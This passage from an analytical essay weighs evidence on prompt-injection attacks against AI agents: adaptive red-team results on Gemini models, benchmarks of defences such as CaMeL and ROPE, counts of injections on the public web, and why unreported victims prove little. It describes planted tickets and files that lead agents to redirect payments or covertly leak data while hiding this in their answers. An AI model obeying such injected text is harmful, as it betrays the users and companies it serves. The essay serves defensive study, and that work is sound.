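| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |

The percentages are the share of scenarios in which no attack succeeded. Gemini 4 Argon had a perfect score until the attacker was as capable as it was. A good result can therefore become outdated even if the product doesn't change, because attackers also get better models.

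The same study also found that defence improved faster than attack over four Gemini models, though not at every step, which is encouraging for people who rely on better models. When each model attacked itself, the share of scenarios that resisted 150 tries was 17% for 3.6 Flash, 82% for 3.7 Flash, 73% for 3.8 Flash and 87% for 4 Argon.

The test was harsher than most real attacks in one way, because the attacking agents received a score for each try and could see the model's response. Someone who sends a help desk a malicious ticket may see only whether any data arrives. The test also ran without Google's defences outside the model. In a smaller comparison with those defences on, a version of the attacker running on GLM-5.3 still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 tries.

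Short tests can mislead even when the attacker adapts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) studied users who attack the chatbot they are talking to, in campaigns of 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on a model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed. A 200-round test would have missed this. With a filter on its output, the chatbot leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, which supports the case for controlling what leaves the product. But these attackers were after information the chatbot held, and an output filter wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a file.

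### How low a failure rate would have to be

The table gives the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in the earlier example of an invented company whose assistant reads a planted ticket 100 times a day. It extends the calculation to lower rates and to a year of 250 working days.

| Chance of success per reading | One day | 20 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 86% | Almost 100% |
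| 0.01% | 1.0% | 18% | 92% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 22% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% |

A failure rate of 0.1% per try is realistic for a strong model facing a persistent attacker. Gemini 4 Argon lost 13 of its 100 scenarios in the first 150 tries. If all scenarios were equally hard, that would be a failure rate of about 0.09% per try. It then lost 21 of the remaining 87 in the next 170 tries, or about 0.16% per try. The rate should have fallen as the easier scenarios dropped out, but it rose, so the attacking agents were probably learning.

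To keep the yearly chance of a successful attack below 1%, the company would need a model that fails against no more than about one attack in 2.5 million. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), so demonstrating this reliability would take about 7.5 million attacks without a success. Even if all 272,000 attacks in the public competition had failed, the true success rate could still have been 0.0011%, which would leave a yearly risk of up to 24%.

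These figures again depend on the readings being independent, and also on the ticket staying in place all year. Still, they show why people who favour structural limits don't accept a low failure rate as proof of safety.

Supporters of better models can reply that the company should also have the model read the ticket less often. If employees deliberately include the ticket only twice a day, a failure rate of 0.001% gives a yearly risk of 0.5%. The acceptable risk also depends on what a successful attack can do. A shop might tolerate one misleading summary a year, but not the theft of every customer's address.

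Researchers could settle the dispute by testing a complete product, with its normal defences on, against attackers that get stronger and have more time. If ten times as many tries by a newer attacking model broke no further scenarios, that would be good evidence that the remaining risk is small. If each new generation of attackers broke defences that had held before, companies would have to assume that some injections will succeed. Gemini 4 Argon's results currently point towards the second outcome, since attackers broke its scenarios at a faster rate as the test went on.

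### What structural limits cost

AgentDojo is the benchmark researchers most often use to measure how much a defence reduces the useful work an agent can do. It gives an agent simulated accounts and tools for banking, travel, Slack and office work, along with 97 tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. An attacker can plant instructions in the files and messages the agent reads, such as to send the money elsewhere. Researchers then check the simulated accounts to count how many tasks the agent completes when there is no attack and how many attacks succeed.

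Ma and colleagues used 57 of these tasks, leaving out the office work, to compare several systems under AutoDojo's adaptive attacks. CaMeL, which plans from the user's request alone and checks where each value came from, was one of them. The others were newer or more flexible:

- Progent has a model turn the user's request into rules about which tool calls to allow, and can update the rules during the task.
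- DRIFT plans the steps in advance and has a model judge any departure from the plan.
- ROPE lets the agent choose its steps freely, but checks where sensitive values such as a payment's recipient came from.

| System | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | GPT-4o-mini: attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.7% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
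| Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |

Across the five models in the study, CaMeL completed between 26% and 53% of the tasks, while undefended agents completed between 63% and 90%. Part of this gap may come from the small models tested, because CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program before it sees any of the data. CaMeL completed twice as many tasks with GPT-5.4-mini as with GPT-4o-mini.

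CaMeL can look like a poor tradeoff for a model that already resists most injections. Without a defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 70% of the tasks, and 1.8% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, the agent completed only 40% of the tasks, and 0.5% of attacks succeeded.

AutoDojo's attacker had only six rounds, and the DeepMind tests suggest that a stronger one would do better against the undefended model. It wouldn't necessarily do better against CaMeL or ROPE, because a check on where a value came from gives the same result however an attacker words the text, provided the policies are correct. Nasr and colleagues didn't test any defence of this kind in 2025, so their results provide little evidence about structural limits.

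FIDES, Microsoft's label-tracking system, let no injections through in its designers' own AgentDojo tests. AutoDojo didn't include it, so there is no usefulness figure for it under the same conditions.

### “Do what this ticket asks”

AgentDojo probably understates how much structural limits would reduce an agent's usefulness in a real product. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes, so an agent that sticks to its original plan can resist attacks and still do well. The benchmark also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, so ignoring all of them barely lowers an agent's score. Real websites contain many such instructions. For example, a checkout page may tell the customer to log in first.

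Li and colleagues built a second benchmark, AgentDyn, with 60 longer tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires the agent to plan as it goes and includes at least one helpful instruction that it has to follow. They tested the defences against a fixed attack.

| System | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o with DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
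| GPT-4o with PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o with Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o with CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 55.0% | 9.0% |

Li and colleagues chose only tasks that nobody can fully plan in advance, so CaMeL's score of zero shows that it can't do this type of task, not that it would fail at all office work. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it would have needed extensive new policies.

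On AgentDyn, false alarms from the PIGuard filter prevented most of the useful work. Filters can therefore reduce usefulness as much as structural limits do, without giving the same protection against an attacker who adapts. The specially trained model preserved the most usefulness, but it still let through almost one attack in ten.

AutoDojo sorts requests into three categories by how much they let the content the agent reads determine its actions. These categories help explain where the drawbacks arise. The examples below apply them to everyday products.

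| Request | What the content decides | What a structural limit can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Change my address to 12 Mill Lane" | Nothing | Allow the change |
| "Pay the bill in this file" | The amount and the recipient | Check the recipient against a trusted record, or ask the user |
| "Do what this ticket asks" | The action itself | Refuse, ask the user, or offer a fixed list of actions |

If content may not determine an assistant's actions, the assistant can't, on its own, fix a bug by following the steps in a Jira ticket, set up a program from the guide in its repository, work through a to-do list in a shared document, or handle whatever arrived in an inbox overnight. It can still summarize the ticket or the inbox and propose the next steps, but a person has to approve them.

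These are also the requests that attackers exploit most easily. In AutoDojo, a fixed attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the content determined the action, and in 43.3% when the user had specified everything. The first figure comes from only four tasks. Progent and DRIFT did much better on such tasks, but often because they had allowed only tools that read data, which also stopped the assistant from doing what the user wanted.

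*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is meant to recover some of this usefulness by letting users delegate to a particular source. A model reads only the user's request and decides which sources may supply each sensitive value. If the user says to follow Alice's email, ordinary software checks that the email came from Alice's account. Values from that email can then go into a payment or a message, but values from a stranger claiming to be Alice can't.

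On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks and let 0.3% of attacks succeed, while the undefended agent completed 46.7% and let 49.6% succeed. ROPE balances task completion and security much better than CaMeL does on these tasks. The AutoDojo study also tested ROPE with GPT-4o-mini but measured 43.3% of tasks completed and 2.1% of fixed attacks succeeding, so the figures depend on the setup. The same researcher led both studies, so an independent test would be more convincing.

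ROPE would help less in the coffee-machine shop. When a support worker tells the assistant to do what a customer's ticket asks, the worker has made the customer a trusted source, and the customer may be the attacker. Proving who wrote the ticket doesn't show that its author should be able to order a refund. The shop would still need a limit on refunds or an approval step.

To measure what it would lose by adopting structural limits, a company could sort a large sample of its employees' requests into AutoDojo's three categories. It could then run them on the same current model, with and without each design, against an adaptive attacker. Ma and colleagues write that people typically leave details to the agent, but they didn't measure how often. If only 2% of help-desk requests let the ticket choose the action, the company could give those to a person and lose very little, but if half did, few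 companies would accept the restriction.

### Injections on the public web

The two disagreements above matter less if hardly anyone attacks these products. In April 2026, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang published the largest count of real injections in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for almost 4,000 known phrases, then checked the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about injection. Including some results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, they found 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

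In the archive alone, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection. An assistant that opened 1,000 random pages a day would encounter one roughly every four months, and most of these injections wouldn't be designed to steal anything.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 |
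| Finding out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replacing the AI system's task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Some injections had more than one purpose. Many came from website owners who didn't want AI companies to copy their content, so counting every injection as a criminal attack would greatly exaggerate the threat.

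Website operators wrote 81% of the injections in the archive. Another 18% were in material that other people had submitted to a site, such as job postings and marketplace listings. Only 220, or 1.8%, were in comments and similar user contributions. This suggests that attackers haven't yet filled public comment sections with instructions for AI systems, even though GitLab and others have shown how harmful such comments can be.

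The injections also usually failed. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized pages that contained them. The models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when they received it with its structure intact. The chatbot plugins that discard a page's structure before the model reads it may therefore be removing a useful protection.

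Google searched the same public archive several times and reported its findings on 23 April 2026. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so both numbers could be small. Most of what it found looked like pranks, experiments or attempts to influence search results. It found few attempts at data theft, and attackers weren't using the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Google still expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems are now more valuable targets and criminals can automate more of the work.

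Four months later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools to target AI agents. This fits Google's prediction, but it doesn't show that criminals have used the tools successfully.

Both web studies searched an archive of public pages, where the most serious attacks are unlikely to appear. The archive excludes emails, support tickets, private projects and most social media. Someone who wants data from a particular company has no reason to publish instructions on a random website when they can email them to the company. Both searches also started from known phrases, so they could miss an attack with unusual wording. Their results are good evidence about careless, untargeted injections but weak evidence about targeted theft.

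### Why a lack of reported victims is weak evidence

Microsoft has reported no victims of EchoLeak or SearchLeak, and the researchers who found ReLeak knew of none either. Researchers may have found these flaws before criminals did, or attacks may have happened without anyone noticing.

The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none have happened if victims rarely notice them. Suppose ten companies have lost data through an assistant, and each has an independent 10% chance of discovering it. The chance that none of them does is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so a lack of reports would be unsurprising. If each company's chance were 90%, a lack of reports would be almost impossible.

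There are good reasons to think the chance is low:

- **The answer can hide the attack.** In most scenarios in the public competition, an attempt counted only if the model's final answer also concealed what it had done. Participants still succeeded 8,648 times.
- **The activity can look normal.** As in RovoBlast, the assistant uses an employee's real account to search documents that the employee is allowed to read.
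- **The records may be incomplete.** If a chatbot doesn't log the text it retrieves, its owner can't search for an injection afterwards.
- **The thief has no reason to reveal it.** Copying a document leaves the original in place, and an attacker with a working method will want to keep using it.

The lack of reports is some evidence against frequent attacks of the kind people would notice. If criminals were regularly using office assistants to delete files or send money, companies would see the damage and some would report it. Some unnoticed theft is therefore more likely to have occurred than a large wave of destructive attacks.

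Microsoft could provide much better evidence. Its email filter has scanned for injected instructions since July 2026, and the company could publish how many messages the filter flags, how many of those are real attacks and how many try to steal data. Whenever researchers disclose a flaw, the product's maker could search its old records for signs of the same attack and say how far back they go. "We searched 12 months of complete logs and found nothing" would be much more reassuring than "We know of no affected customers."

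Companies could also look for attacks that nobody has described yet. A help desk could add a few fake customer records, each containing a web address that appears nowhere else. No employee would have a reason to open those addresses, so a visit to one would suggest that someone had stolen the record. If thousands of help desks did this for a year and saw no visits, that would be good evidence that theft through assistants is rare. But this method would miss a thief who never opened the address, and it wouldn't detect false summaries.
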